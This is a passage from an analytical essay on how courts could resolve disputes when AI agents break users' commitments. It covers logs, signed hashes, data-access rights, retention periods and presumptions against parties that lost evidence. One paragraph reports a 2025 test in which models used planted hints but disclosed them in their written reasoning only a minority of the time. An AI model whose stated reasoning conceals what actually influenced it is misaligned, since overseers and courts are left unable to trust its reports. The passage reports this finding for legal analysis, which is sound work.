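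Showing users the translation reduces these mistakes only if they read it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictional social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% missed the clause. A four-line mandate is much easier to check than pages of terms, but a user who approves several a day may stop reading those too. A court should give more weight to Ana's approval if the screen displayed "NON-REFUNDABLE" in large letters than if she had to open a menu to find it.

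Goodwin expects disputes between users and providers to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The agent's understanding is the hardest to prove. Desai and Riedl hope that explanations will help users deal with an agent's mistakes afterwards. Many agents already write out their reasoning, but this text can omit what influenced the model.

In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions to test whether models' written reasoning would disclose their use. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the test is a good reason not to treat an agent's written reasoning as proof that it did or didn't break a commitment.

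Courts can often decide a claim without knowing why the assistant broke a commitment. If the log shows that Ana asked for a refundable room, that the hotel's page described the room as non-refundable and that the assistant booked it, she has proved that the assistant disobeyed her. The reason matters mainly if she also has to prove that the provider was careless, and then test results and earlier complaints would probably be more useful than the assistant's own explanation.

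### Who keeps the log and who can see it

The provider of Ana's assistant normally holds the log of what she told it, and the hotel holds the log of what its agent offered. This arrangement works quite well in version A, because Ana's provider has little reason to protect the hotel. In version B she wants to sue the provider, so the company that holds her log has a reason to protect itself.

A good arrangement would have both sides keep a log and exchange signed hashes of it when they make a deal. Neither could then alter its records without contradicting the hash the other holds. The hotel would not need to see Ana's private conversation with her assistant, because a hash does not reveal the text it was made from.

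Short pieces of information need extra protection. If a hash covers only a price, a company can hash every price up to $1,000 and see which one matches. AP2 therefore requires a random value in each hash, which makes guessing impractical. The agent can then reveal one limit, with its random value, and keep the others hidden. The approval screen may also add fake hashes so that a merchant cannot count the limits the user set.

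Logs can reveal a lot about people who never used the agent. Ana may have told her assistant that her mother uses a wheelchair and cannot manage the airport train. The hotel needs to know about the wheelchair if it sends a car, but the card network does not. Deleting personal information also conflicts with keeping evidence. The provider can store the conversation outside the log and put only its hash in the log. It can then delete the conversation without breaking the chain, but the remaining hash will no longer help anyone prove what Ana said.

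Ana's right to see the records depends on where she lives. In the EU and Britain, she can ask a company for a copy of her personal data, which should include her own conversations, and the company normally has a month to answer. The United States has no general equivalent, although California gives its residents a similar right against larger businesses. The AI AGENT Act would give users a right to their agents' records. Without such a right, Ana may have to sue first and then ask the court to order the company to produce the records.

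The log also has to last until the customer needs it. She has 60 days to dispute a credit-card charge, but four years to sue over a written contract in California and six years to sue over most contracts in England. If the provider deleted its logs after 90 days, she could use them for the card dispute but might have no records left for a later lawsuit.

### When one side kept no records

Courts have long been suspicious of people who withhold evidence. In Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

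Modern American rules set tighter limits on what a court can infer from lost data. A federal judge can have a jury assume that missing electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party had a duty to preserve them because it expected a lawsuit, and lost them intending to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order only milder measures to make up for the harm. Ana should therefore write to the provider as soon as she finds the mistake and ask it to keep her records, which would make it much harder for the provider to argue that it deleted them innocently.

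The English Court of Appeal went further in a case where a business had a duty to create the evidence. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), a man claimed that noise on his employer's ships had damaged his hearing. The company should have measured the noise but never did. The court held that judges in such a case should view the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically. If a law required hotels to log what their agents promised, a court could treat a missing log the same way.

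The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a stronger presumption. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court must presume that its product was defective. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses like Ana's. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have included a similar presumption of carelessness for negligence claims.

Card disputes already put some of this burden on banks, since a US credit-card issuer has to prove that the customer authorised a purchase.

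Some laws give certain electronic logs extra weight as evidence. Under EU rules, courts presume that the records in an approved electronic ledger are complete, unaltered and in the right order. Under Vermont law, courts presume that records on a blockchain, a log that many computers share, are authentic, but not that their contents are true.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows why that distinction matters. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. English courts ordinarily presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts without the branches knowing. A hash-linked log with outside copies might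 have exposed secret changes, but it would also have preserved the false shortfalls created by the bugs.

A reasonable rule for AI agents would have courts presume against a business that used an agent to make deals and kept no log when it easily could have. The claimant should first have to produce some evidence of the promise, because otherwise anyone could claim that a hotel had promised a $1 room and demand that the hotel disprove it. The hotel should be able to answer with other evidence, such as a confirmation email that Ana received before she paid. If her assistant's log shows an offer of $120 and the hotel has no record of the conversation, the court should accept that the hotel offered $120.
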